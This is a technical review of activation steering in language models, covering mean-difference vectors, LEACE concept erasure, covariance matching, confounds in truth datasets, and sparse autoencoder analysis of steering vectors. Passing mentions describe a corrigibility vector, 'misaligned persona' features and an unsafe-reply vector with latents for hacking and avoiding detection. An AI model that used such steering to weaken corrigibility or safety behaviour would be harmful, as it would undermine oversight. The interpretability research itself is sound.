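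A trained classifier's weights can point in nearly the same direction as the mean difference Δ. If logistic regression starts from zero weights and the classes are equally large, the first step of gradient descent is exactly along Δ. Later steps turn the weights towards the direction that best separates the training examples, so the weights stay closer to Δ if training stops early.

### Matching means and matching covariances

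In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) compare whole sets of activations instead of pairs. They look for an affine map, h → Wh + b, that makes the mean of the source class (such as toxic text) match the mean of the target class (non-toxic text). Of these maps, they want the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance moved. The map is applied only to activations from the source class.

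Among affine maps Wx + b that match the means, the one with W = I and b = Δ has the smallest average squared change, where Δ runs from the source mean to the target mean. To match the means, the activations must move by Δ on average. The average squared distance moved is then ‖Δ‖² plus the variance of the individual movements, which is zero only if every activation moves by the same vector. The argument doesn't assume that the map is affine, so no nonlinear map could match the means with a smaller change.

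Most researchers add the vector to every activation, including those that already show the concept. An activation at the target mean then moves to μ₊ + Δ, which the theorem does not cover. This is consistent with the losses Im and Li measured on questions the model already answered as intended. Applying the map as the theorem requires means classifying each activation while the model is running. In their toxicity experiment, Singh and colleagues steered an activation only when it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. They found that this rule worked better than a trained classifier.

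A translation leaves the shape of a cloud unchanged. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ₋ for the source and Σ₊ for the target, matching both the means and the covariances also requires a linear map. Singh and colleagues derive the one that moves the activations least:

W = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2), with b = μ₊ − Wμ₋.

The map produces the target covariance because WΣ₋W = Σ₊. For Gaussian clouds, it is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. If the covariances are equal, W is the identity matrix and the map is again a translation by Δ.

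In one dimension, W is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Take a source with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a target with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The map is

x → 3 + 0.5x.

A translation sends x to 3 + x and leaves the standard deviation at 1, twice the target's 0.5. It moves a source point at 2 to 5, which is four standard deviations above the target mean. The covariance-matching map sends the same point to 4, only two standard deviations above. This map fits the target better and raises the average squared movement only from 9 to 9.25.

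Singh and colleagues tested both maps on short biographies. They used a small network to classify the biographies by gender and moved the activations of those classified as male towards the female ones. They then trained a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. The table shows the root mean square, over professions, of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the correct profession. It also includes LEACE, the 2023 erasure method.

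| Model | No change | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariances reduced the gap much more than translation did, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points compared with the unmodified activations. So the male and female activations must differ in covariance as well as in mean. But in a second experiment, on dialect and sentiment, the two maps performed about equally well.

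These tests trained a new classifier on the altered activations and did not steer any text. To test text generation, Singh and colleagues applied the maps to the last layer of GPT-2 large, sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest toxicity score among them. The average of these scores fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with translation and to 0.29 with covariance matching. The text's perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with translation and to 30.7 with covariance matching. Several methods that need further training or extra computation for each token did better, with toxicity as low as 0.21 and a perplexity of about 27.

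The covariance-matching map is also harder to estimate than Δ. It uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, so it has the same problem as w when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Singh and colleagues reduced the Llama 2 activations to 768 dimensions before fitting the map.

### Erasing a concept with Δ and w together

Belrose's theorem also shows that linear probes for a binary concept do no better than a constant predictor exactly when the two class means are equal (Δ = 0). An admissible predictor needs βᵀΔ > 0, which is impossible if Δ = 0. If Δ is not zero, a predictor with β along Δ is admissible once it is scaled correctly. Ordinary steering does not make the means equal, because it adds αΔ to every activation and so shifts both means by the same amount.

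LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change that an affine map can achieve. Its general formula uses the covariance between the activations and the label. Belrose's second EleutherAI post (2023) shows that for a binary concept this covariance is p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the share of texts with the concept. Substituting it into the formula gives

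h → h − [wᵀ(h − μ) / wᵀΔ] Δ,

where μ is the overall mean and w = Σ⁻¹Δ. The number in brackets is the filter's estimate of how much of the concept the activation contains, and the map subtracts that amount along the pattern, Δ. For texts with the concept, the bracket averages 1 − p, and for texts without it, −p, so both class means end up at μ.

A simpler method projects out Δ, which replaces w with Δ inside the bracket. In the earlier example, a true statement with 2 units more formality than average has an activation of (2.2, 1.6) relative to the overall mean, with (1, 0) from truth and (1.2, 1.6) from formality. Projection removes the whole first coordinate and leaves (0, 1.6), which destroys much of the information about formality. LEACE uses the second coordinate to estimate how much of the first comes from formality, and leaves (1.09, 1.6).

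Across all statements in the example, the average squared change is 2.69 for projection and 1.38 for LEACE. Belrose's second post proves that when the label of every statement is known, the smallest change shifts each activation by half of Δ towards the other class. In the example, this gives an average squared change of 1.00.

The shift in this version depends on the label, so it can leave a nonlinear trace of the label. In preliminary experiments, Belrose found that neural networks trained from scratch on the edited activations often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original ones. LEACE doesn't use the label when it edits an activation, so it cannot add information about the label.

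### From erasing to switching

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) extends LEACE from deleting a concept to replacing it with another. The paper first proves that projecting out Δ is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and their total covariance is the identity matrix. In that case, w and Δ point the same way. Real activations rarely satisfy this condition, so the two methods differ in practice.

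Researchers sometimes replace a concept with its opposite by reflecting the activation, which means subtracting twice its component along Δ. Gaintseva and colleagues derive a better version, LEACE-Switch, which subtracts twice what LEACE would. This reverses the sign of the covariance between activations and label with the least possible change to the activations. But LEACE-Switch assumes that every text belongs to one of two classes, and it swaps them in both directions, so steering a model from horses to motorcycles would also turn motorcycles into horses.

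MidSteer instead requires the steered activations to have the same covariance with the source label as the original ones had with the target label. Write c₁ for the covariance between the activations and the source label ("horse"), c₂ for the covariance with the target label ("motorcycle"), and T for the total covariance matrix. For one pair of concepts, the solution is

h → h + [c₁ᵀT⁻¹(h − μ) / c₁ᵀT⁻¹c₁] (c₂ − c₁).

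The bracket measures the source concept with a discriminant direction. The map then removes that amount of the source and adds the same amount of the target. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, and c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch. A prompt about motorcycles contains little "horse", so the map should hardly change its activations.

The image generator SDXL behaved this way. All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. On prompts for motorcycles, the score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with reflection and LEACE-Switch, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

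Gaintseva and colleagues also steered Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness, multiplying the change by a strength β. A full switch corresponds to β = 2 for reflection and LEACE-Switch, and to β = 1 for MidSteer.

| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts kept (0–10) | Similarity to unsteered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| Reflection, β = 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
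| LEACE-Switch, β = 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer, β = 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 8.50 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer, β = 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.94 |

The fairest comparison is probably between LEACE-Switch at β = 5, which makes 2.5 full switches, and MidSteer at β = 3, because both changed the model's answers to general exam questions by the same amount. MidSteer reduced toxicity more. Helpfulness never rose above the unsteered level, so MidSteer removed the source concept without visibly adding the target.

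The experiment's baseline is reflection, so it doesn't test the ordinary recipe of adding αΔ. It does show that using the covariance to measure a concept can preserve other content much better. The researchers estimated the total covariance from 50,000 texts, far more than most steering studies use, but they had to do this only once per model.

### Assumptions that real networks break

The theorems describe a single activation, a fixed linear readout or a pair of known distributions. Language models depart from this picture in several ways:

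- Later layers may not read the concept linearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares a nonlinear probe with a linear reading through the model's own output matrix. For concepts that only the nonlinear probe could detect, adding the mean difference had no effect.

- The readout can change from prompt to prompt. For small vectors, one can approximate the effect of steering by the derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, but these depend on the activation itself. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that the matrix of derivatives has an effective rank of only 57 in a Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model. Most directions therefore barely affect the output, and very different vectors can steer equally well. The smallest change to the activations is not the only one that works.

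- The response is not proportional to the strength. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts, then had the unsteered model reread the output to measure how much of the concept it contained. On texts about a narrower concept, the larger model showed no effect until a strength of about 0.10 to 0.15. At a strength of 2, adding a concept's vector left less of the concept in the output of both models than there was without steering.

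- Steered activations are not ones that the model would produce itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that for almost every setting of the weights, no prompt gives exactly the activations that result from adding a mean difference. This is less alarming than it sounds, since prompts form a discrete set and almost any shift would miss all of their activations. The theorem does not show how far away the nearest one is. But matching the class means doesn't ensure that later layers treat a steered activation like a natural one.

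- The activations used to build the vector can differ from those that it steers. Singh and colleagues fitted their maps to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied them at every step of generation, and they suggest this as a reason for their weaker results on toxicity. Steering also changes the tokens that the model writes, which in turn changes the activations at later positions, while all of these theorems consider a single step.

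## What happens when the target concept is correlated with other features?

The theorems about adding Δ take two sets of activations as given and don't cover why they differ. If the true statements in a dataset are also more formal than the false ones, Δ partly represents formality, and adding it makes the model's text more formal too. The size of this side effect depends mainly on the texts used to compute Δ, but some concepts may stay correlated however carefully a researcher chooses those texts.

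### The mean difference as a weighted sum

In the linear model of an activation, h = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + noise, the feature directions dᵢ are the same for every text. Averaging therefore affects only the amounts fᵢ. If the noise has the same mean in both sets, it cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

Δ = Σᵢ (E[fᵢ|+] − E[fᵢ|−]) dᵢ.

Here E[fᵢ|+] is the average amount of feature i in texts with the concept, and E[fᵢ|−] is the average in texts without it. We call their difference the class gap of feature i. The target has a large gap by design. Any other feature with a gap is a confound, and adding αΔ changes its amount by α times that gap.

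The angles between the directions do not affect their weights in Δ. In the earlier example, the formality direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the truth direction, but formality had the same average in both classes, so its weight in Δ was zero.

An unrelated feature rarely has a gap of exactly zero in a finite sample. Formality had a standard deviation of 2 in that example, so with 50 texts per class its gap has a standard error of 2√(2/50) = 0.4. With 500 texts per class, the standard error falls to 0.13. Adding texts shrinks chance gaps like this one, but not gaps caused by how the researcher chose the texts.

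The amounts in the formula also depend on how the model represents each text, so they can differ from a researcher's labels. If a model infers expertise from confident wording, its activations on confident texts will contain more of its "expertise" feature, even if human judges rate the speakers in both sets as equally expert. A model may use a single direction for two concepts that nearly always occur together in its training text. No choice of texts can then separate them, because the sum contains only one dᵢ for both.

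### Adding a confound to the worked example

Let truth again lie along t = (1, 0) with a class gap of 2, and formality along f = (0.6, 0.8). This time each statement is either formal or informal, and formal ones contain 4.12 more units of formality. If 62% of the true statements are formal but only 38% of the false ones, formality has a class gap of 1. Its variance within each class is still 4, so the within-class covariance Σ is the same as before. The two directions become

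Δ = 2t + f = (2.6, 0.8)

w = Σ⁻¹Δ = (5.43, −3.43) = 8.00t − 4.28f.

Adding Δ now raises formality by 1 unit for every 2 units of truth. Adding the discriminant direction w causes the opposite error, lowering formality by 1.07 units for every 2 units of truth.

Before the confound was added, w was 8.00t − 4.52f, so a formality gap of 1 between the classes changed it by only 0.24f. Formality varies so much within each class that it is a weak indicator of truth, and w mostly corrects for that variation. This correction improves classification but does not remove the confound. w would have no formality component only if the gap were about 19.

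### Truth and close association

Datasets of true and false statements contain a confound of this kind. The city and country are closely associated in the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" but not in the false statement "The city of Paris is in Poland". Negation reverses the pattern, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but still pairs a city with its own country. Marks and Tegmark use these two features, truth and association, to explain why training on statements together with their negations helps.

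Let truth have a class gap of g and association a class gap of a, with unit directions t and c. Then

Δ(affirmative) = gt + ac

Δ(negated) = gt − ac.

If the researcher pools equal numbers of both kinds, the association terms cancel and leave gt. If t and c are orthogonal, the cosine between the two separate mean differences is

(g² − a²)/(g² + a²).

The cosine similarity between the true-false directions for statements and for their negations is −1 when only association has a gap between true and false examples, 0 when the association and truth gaps are equal, and close to 1 when the truth gap is much larger. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions. The two directions then became perpendicular and finally aligned, as we would expect if the model computes association first and truth later.

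The cancellation may also explain why steering weakened in the 13B model after they added "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones, a result that puzzled them. In that model, true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, so pooling them cancels most of the vector. In the 70B model they separate in the same direction, and pooling hardly changed the steering effect. For cities, where pooling helped, the axes were already nearly aligned at the layers used for steering.

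The vector built from likely and unlikely text steered well but classified some datasets worse than chance. In the weighted sum, the gap between the two kinds of text is large for probability and perhaps zero for truth. In the steering test, the true translations were also more probable. But for negated translations, log probability and truth have a correlation of −0.89 in LLaMA-2-70B, so a probe for probability fails on them.

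The truth vectors likely add something besides text probability, though. Probability correlates with truth at 0.85 for city statements and at −0.63 for their negations, so pooling the two sets should cancel much of the probability component. In the 13B model, the pooled vector still had a larger effect on false statements (0.85) than the vector from likely text (0.70). Steering on negated translations would have been a stricter test.

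### Later tests of truth directions

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) separated a general truth direction from a polarity-sensitive one, which points one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones. The polarity-sensitive direction behaves like the association feature.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations of those statements. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5 as success. The probes failed for all six topics on Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for four on Llama-3.1-8B, five on Llama-3.1-70B and all six on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, four kinds of probe gave similar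 results, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models rather than the probes.

The choice of layer may account for some of the failures. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained logistic probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for city statements were almost perfect from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share.

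Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, which Bao and colleagues also chose for Llama-3.1-8B. Both groups picked layers where the distance between the classes was largest relative to their spread. True and false statements separate well at such a layer, but a confound can produce the separation. Choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy has the same problem.

Poulis and colleagues also added the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, this made the probe directions in the early and middle layers almost orthogonal to those from statements without the question. Some of this change may come from the covariance of the activations, since logistic regression weights depend on it as well as on the class means. None of these later tests steered a model, so they identify confounds in the activations but don't measure how those confounds affect steering.

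### When two concepts coincide in every training text

A confound can also match the target perfectly. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to judge sums correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. Bob's answers have a first digit that is one too high, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42. On Alice's sums, "this is correct" and "the model will answer True" have the same labels, so a probe trained on those labels could learn either one.

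One experiment trained probes on Alice's easy sums and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the model's answer no longer matches whether the sum is correct. Averaged over 24 fine-tuned models, the mean difference identified correct sums with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the discriminant direction. For comparison, the models' own answers to Alice's hard sums scored 0.89. The probes therefore mostly found correctness, although the training labels fitted both concepts equally well. In layers closer to the output, some supervised probes instead tracked the model's upcoming answer.

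The formula for Δ does not favour correctness here, since both features differ between the classes and both contribute to Δ. The mean difference may have transferred best because w gives extra weight to whatever varies least within the training classes, and what varies least can change in a new context. This advantage is in classification, however, and adding this Δ could well change both the model's judgement and its answer.

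### Personality traits

Steering vectors for different personality traits often point in similar directions. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.60. Steering with only the "nervous" vector also made the text more careless, with an effect 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

The cosine between two steering vectors can't show whether either is contaminated. A cosine of 0.60 could mean that both vectors are clean and the feature directions themselves overlap that much. It could also arise from orthogonal feature directions, d₁ and d₂, if the "nervous" texts contain a third as much carelessness as nervousness and the "careless" texts contain a third as much nervousness as carelessness. The vectors are then d₁ + d₂/3 and d₂ + d₁/3, and their cosine is (2/3)/(10/9) = 0.6. Adding the "nervous" vector would leave the amount of carelessness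 unchanged in the first case but raise it by a third of a unit in the second.

Some methods for steering several traits at once assume or impose orthogonal vectors, according to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026). That paper instead builds a vector directly from texts that show the desired combination of traits. This avoids adding up the side effects of single-trait vectors, but each combination requires new texts, which can have their own confounds.

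### Removing a known confound

The most direct remedy is to counterbalance the texts so that the confound is equally common in both sets. To make false statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark chose each wrong country as often as it appeared in the true statements, so "China" did not end a larger share of false statements than of true ones. For statements that join two claims with "and", they made each claim true independently with probability 1/√2, so that half of the combined statements were true.

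If the texts already exist, a researcher can compute stratified means. In the formality example, the researcher subtracts the false mean from the true mean separately among formal and informal statements, then averages the two differences. Both differences are (2, 0), so the confound disappears. But this method requires enough texts of both classes for every combination of confound values, and ten yes-or-no confounds have 1,024 combinations.

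Multiple regression needs fewer texts because it assumes that the effects add. It fits

h = b₀ + T·b_T + F·b_F + error,

where T is 1 for true statements, F is 1 for formal ones, and each b is a vector. Averaging this equation within each class and subtracting gives

Δ = b_T + (share formal among true − share formal among false)·b_F.

In the example, b_F is 4.12f and the shares differ by 0.24, so the second term is 0.24 × 4.12f ≈ f, which is the contamination in Δ. The regression estimates b_T and b_F together and returns b_T = 2t.

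Including both labels in the regression makes the estimate of b_T noisier when the labels are correlated. A correlation of r multiplies the variance of b_T by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.24 this adds 6%, but at r = 0.95 the researcher needs about ten times as many texts for the same precision. At r = 1 the regression has no unique solution.

An additive regression can also miss a confound. If we code truth and polarity as +1 and −1, close association is their product. Unless the dataset is balanced, a regression on truth and polarity alone mixes the effect of association into the truth coefficient, so the researcher has to add the product as a third variable. If the dataset has only affirmative statements, the product equals truth, and regression cannot separate association from truth.

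A common shortcut is to orthogonalise, which means subtracting the part of Δ that lies along the confound's direction. Here fᵀΔ = 2.2, and

Δ − 2.2f = (1.28, −0.96) = 2t − 1.2f.

The contamination was only 1 unit of f, but the projection removes 2.2, because the truth direction itself lies partly along f. The table scales each vector to add 2 units of truth:

| Vector | Coordinates | Change in formality |
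|---|---|---|
| Mean difference Δ | (2.60, 0.80) | +1.00 |
| Discriminant direction w | (1.36, −0.86) | −1.07 |
| Δ orthogonalised against formality | (1.28, −0.96) | −1.20 |
| Regression on both labels | (2.00, 0.00) | 0.00 |

Steering with the orthogonalised vector leaves the dot product fᵀh unchanged, so orthogonalising makes sense if later layers measure formality by that dot product. If the amounts of the features matter instead, orthogonalising can be worse than doing nothing. It also shortens the vector, here from 2.72 to 1.60.

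*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that its trait directions were correlated, for example those for agreeableness and openness. Making all the directions orthogonal reduced the correlations but substantially weakened steering. The paper attributes this to the projection removing structure that the traits share and that the model needs in order to respond coherently.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, tried to filter out unrelated signals without identifying them. To build a gender vector, they subtracted the average activation of neutral prompts from every activation. They then gave more weight to prompts on which the model strongly favoured one gender, scaled the female and male averages to length 1 and subtracted one from the other. In six of eight models, removing each activation's component along this vector left less gender bias than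 removing its component along the plain mean difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bias score fell from 0.65 to 0.32 with this vector and to 0.60 with the mean difference.

The neutral prompts probably contribute little on their own. Subtracting the same vector from both averages doesn't change their difference, so the subtraction affects the result only through the scaling to length 1. The weights can help by widening the gap between the classes on the target concept, but they also widen the gap on any confound that grows with the model's preference.

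### The causal inner product

Orthogonalising relies on ordinary angles, which may not be the right ones. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study this problem at the model's last layer. There the logit of token y is hᵀγ(y), where h is the activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every h with A⁻ᵀh leaves all the output probabilities unchanged. This replacement can change the cosines between concepts, so training does not determine them.

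They choose among the possible geometries using the idea of causally separable concepts, which are concepts that can each change without the other. Gender and language are separable because each gender has its own word in each language ("king" and "queen" in English, "roi" and "reine" in French). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is one under which all causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

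Park and colleagues then assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to the inner product γᵀC⁻¹γ′, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The assumption still leaves one free parameter per dimension, and they set all of these parameters to 1 without a principle for doing so.

The steering vector for a concept is C⁻¹γ_W, where γ_W is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". This resembles w = Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ⁻¹ turns a pattern into a filter. But γ_W is already a filter, since the model takes its dot product with h, and multiplying by C⁻¹ turns it into a shift that changes that filter's output without changing the others. For example, if the filters for gender and language are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the gender shift is proportional to (1, −0.75), whose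 dot product with the language filter is zero.

In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts tested were nearly orthogonal under this inner product. Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the relative likelihood of "King" and "king". The most likely next word after "Long live the" changed from "king" to "queen".

The orthogonality is weaker evidence than the steering because, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows, multiplying by C⁻¹ᐟ² makes almost everything nearly orthogonal, including joy and sadness, categories of random words, and concepts in an untrained output matrix. The same objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses near-zero inner products as a sign that concepts are separable, although large inner products can still reveal an association.

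The method also needs pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs and that one pair can express several concepts. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers, where most researchers steer, to future work.

### Can data identify a steering vector?

A steering vector is identifiable if enough data would determine its direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that a model's behaviour alone cannot determine this direction. For a small vector v, the change in the logits is approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect under this approximation. However, the proof needs a single v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0 on every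 prompt, and J changes from prompt to prompt.

The experiments only partly support this. The paper computes its low effective ranks from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, and it does not verify that the unused directions are those that J maps to approximately zero. Adding a random orthogonal vector hardly changed classifier scores for traits such as formality, but it moved the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so the outputs were not the same.

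In one comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 produced similar sentiment scores. The paper treats this as evidence that very different vectors are equivalent. The similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which steering vectors can be identified from data. The method uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts and trains a network to reconstruct each difference in activations from as few concept changes as possible. This sparsity requirement lets the network recover each concept's direction, up to order and scale, instead of only arbitrary linear mixtures of the concepts.

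The proof assumes that concepts are linear and that the directions of all the changing concepts are linearly independent. The pairs must also vary enough that, for any concept, every other concept changes in at least one pair that leaves the first fixed. Concepts may be correlated, but two that always change together cannot be separated.

Affirmative city statements fail this requirement because changing whether a statement is true also changes whether its city and country are associated. Adding negated statements meets it. Compared with "Paris is in France", the statement "Paris is not in France" changes truth and polarity but keeps the association, while "Paris is not in Poland" changes association and polarity but is still true.

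## What do sparse autoencoder features show about a mean difference?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can help researchers identify the confounds in a steering vector. Researchers can't observe a model's features directly, but an SAE approximates them by turning each activation into a list of latent values. Researchers can then average each latent within each class and subtract the averages to estimate each feature's class gap. It is easy to average the activations before encoding them by mistake, and a latent's label may not accurately describe what it represents.

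### Encode first, then subtract

For a single activation, an SAE gives

h = Dz + b + e,

where z is the list of latent values, the columns of the matrix D are the decoder directions, b is a constant offset called the decoder bias, and e is the reconstruction error, the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. Averaging this equation within each class and subtracting removes b and leaves

Δ = D(z̄₊ − z̄₋) + (ē₊ − ē₋).

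The first term has the same form as the weighted sum of feature directions, with differences in average latent values in place of the class gaps. The equation holds for any SAE, even one with random weights, because e is defined as the remainder. So the equation accounts for all of Δ but doesn't show that the latents mean anything.

The researcher has to encode each activation separately because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. For example, if the encoder computes 6 for a latent on one text and −2 on four others, the latent's values are 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.2. Encoding the average activation would give −0.4, which becomes 0, so the latent would seem inactive.

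Encoding Δ itself causes larger errors. Suppose again that truth lies along t = (1, 0) and formality along f = (0.6, 0.8). An SAE has learned both directions perfectly, as well as the offset b = (−4, −4) that all activations share. True statements contain 3 units of truth and 1 of formality on average, and false ones contain 1 of truth and 2 of formality, so Δ = 2t − f = (1.4, −0.8).

| Calculation | Truth latent | Formality latent |
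|---|---|---|
| Average over true statements | 3 | 1 |
| Average over false statements | 1 | 2 |
| Difference of the averages | 2 | −1 |
| Encoding Δ | 3 | 4 |
| Encoding a vector of zeros | 1 | 5 |
| Encoding 10Δ | 21 | 0 |

Only the difference of the averages is correct. Encoding Δ gives 4 units of formality, although Δ lowers formality. Most of that value comes from the missing offset, since a vector of zeros gives 5. Making Δ ten times longer reduces the offset's influence, but the negative formality component then becomes 0. The decoder still rebuilds Δ exactly from the values 3 and 4 because it adds (−4, −4) back. Latent values can therefore be misleading even when the reconstruction is perfect.

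### The same errors in a real steering vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found both errors in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a corrigibility vector from 340 contrastive pairs at layer 14, where steering worked best, and passed it through an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection released by Google DeepMind. They then did the same with a vector of zeros. The highest latent values were nearly the same:

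| Latent | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A steering vector is much shorter than a typical activation, so the encoder's constants dominate its output. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the encoder direction for latent 4888, and the encoder adds a constant of 86.20 to cancel it. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes that shared component, and lengthening the difference vector doesn't restore it.

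The second error is that a non-negative code can't represent negative coefficients. Of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so their coefficients in Δ should be negative. We would expect about half for almost any two similar sets of prompts, and this percentage doesn't measure how large the negative coefficients are.

The encoder can also turn a negative coefficient on one latent into a positive coefficient on another. Latent 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts but not on the positive ones. Its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of latent 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. If Δ contains −1 unit of latent 14004's direction, that component adds 0.82 to Δ's dot product with latent 3517's direction. The encoder therefore gave latent 3517 a positive coefficient in the corrigibility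 vector.

Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the activations first and then subtracting, but left testing this to future work. They noted the drawback that the SAE would make an error on both members of each pair.

### What later work did

Several later methods encode the texts before taking the difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) encodes both sets of texts and sorts the latents into positive and negative by the difference in their average values. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) also subtracts the averages, but keeps only the largest positive differences. In the example above, this would keep 2t and drop −f. The result might be a better steering vector if formality is a confound, but it no longer describes Δ.

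*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* skips the encoder. It takes the mean difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on harmful data and projects it onto the SAE's directions. If projecting means taking dot products with the decoder directions, this allows negative values and avoids the encoder's constants, but features with overlapping directions affect each other's scores. In the example, fᵀΔ is 0.2, so formality would get a small positive score even though its true coefficient is −1.

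Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (*Disentangling Steering Vectors*, 2026) instead trained a new SAE on differences between activations. They matched each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtracted the two. The SAE had just 16 latents. Because it was trained on differences, a difference is a normal input for its encoder. The latents are still non-negative, but a feature that is rarer in the positive texts can have its own latent, with a decoder direction that points away from the feature.

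They scaled Δ up to the length of the training differences and passed it through this SAE. The reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with Δ and used 9 to 14 of the 16 latents. The high similarity is unsurprising because Δ lies close to the centre of the SAE's training vectors. The result still shows that these steering vectors are sums of many parts, at least in this dictionary.

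One of their vectors was the mean of unsafe replies minus the mean of safe ones. To name each latent, the researchers steered the model with that latent's decoder direction and had GPT-5.4 describe how the text changed. In Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, the latents in the "unsafe" vector included ones for breaking into computer systems, disinformation, grooming a victim and avoiding detection. Another latent made the model call requests illegal, which is close to the opposite of what an unsafe vector should do. Most of the others represent subjects that unsafe replies tend to discuss, so the vector partly encodes topic.

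These names depend on a language model's judgement and were not checked against human labels. Hiramatsu and colleagues also kept only latents that had a consistent effect, which explains part of the apparent coherence. When they applied the same filter to 16 randomly chosen activation differences in each of eight settings, 13 passed in total, compared with 36 latents from the SAEs.

### Why the encoder and decoder directions differ

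Fel and colleagues pointed out that, for each latent, a row of the encoder's weight matrix acts as a filter and the decoder direction acts as a pattern. These roles follow from the training objective.

Suppose the latent values are fixed and we choose D to make the average squared error as small as possible. This is a multiple regression of the activations on the latents, with the solution

D = Cov(h, z) Cov(z)⁻¹.

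Each decoder direction is therefore the average change in the activation when its latent rises by 1 and the others stay the same. Regression on both labels removed the formality confound from the truth vector in the same way. But an SAE learns its variables without labels, so they may not match the concepts a researcher would have labelled.

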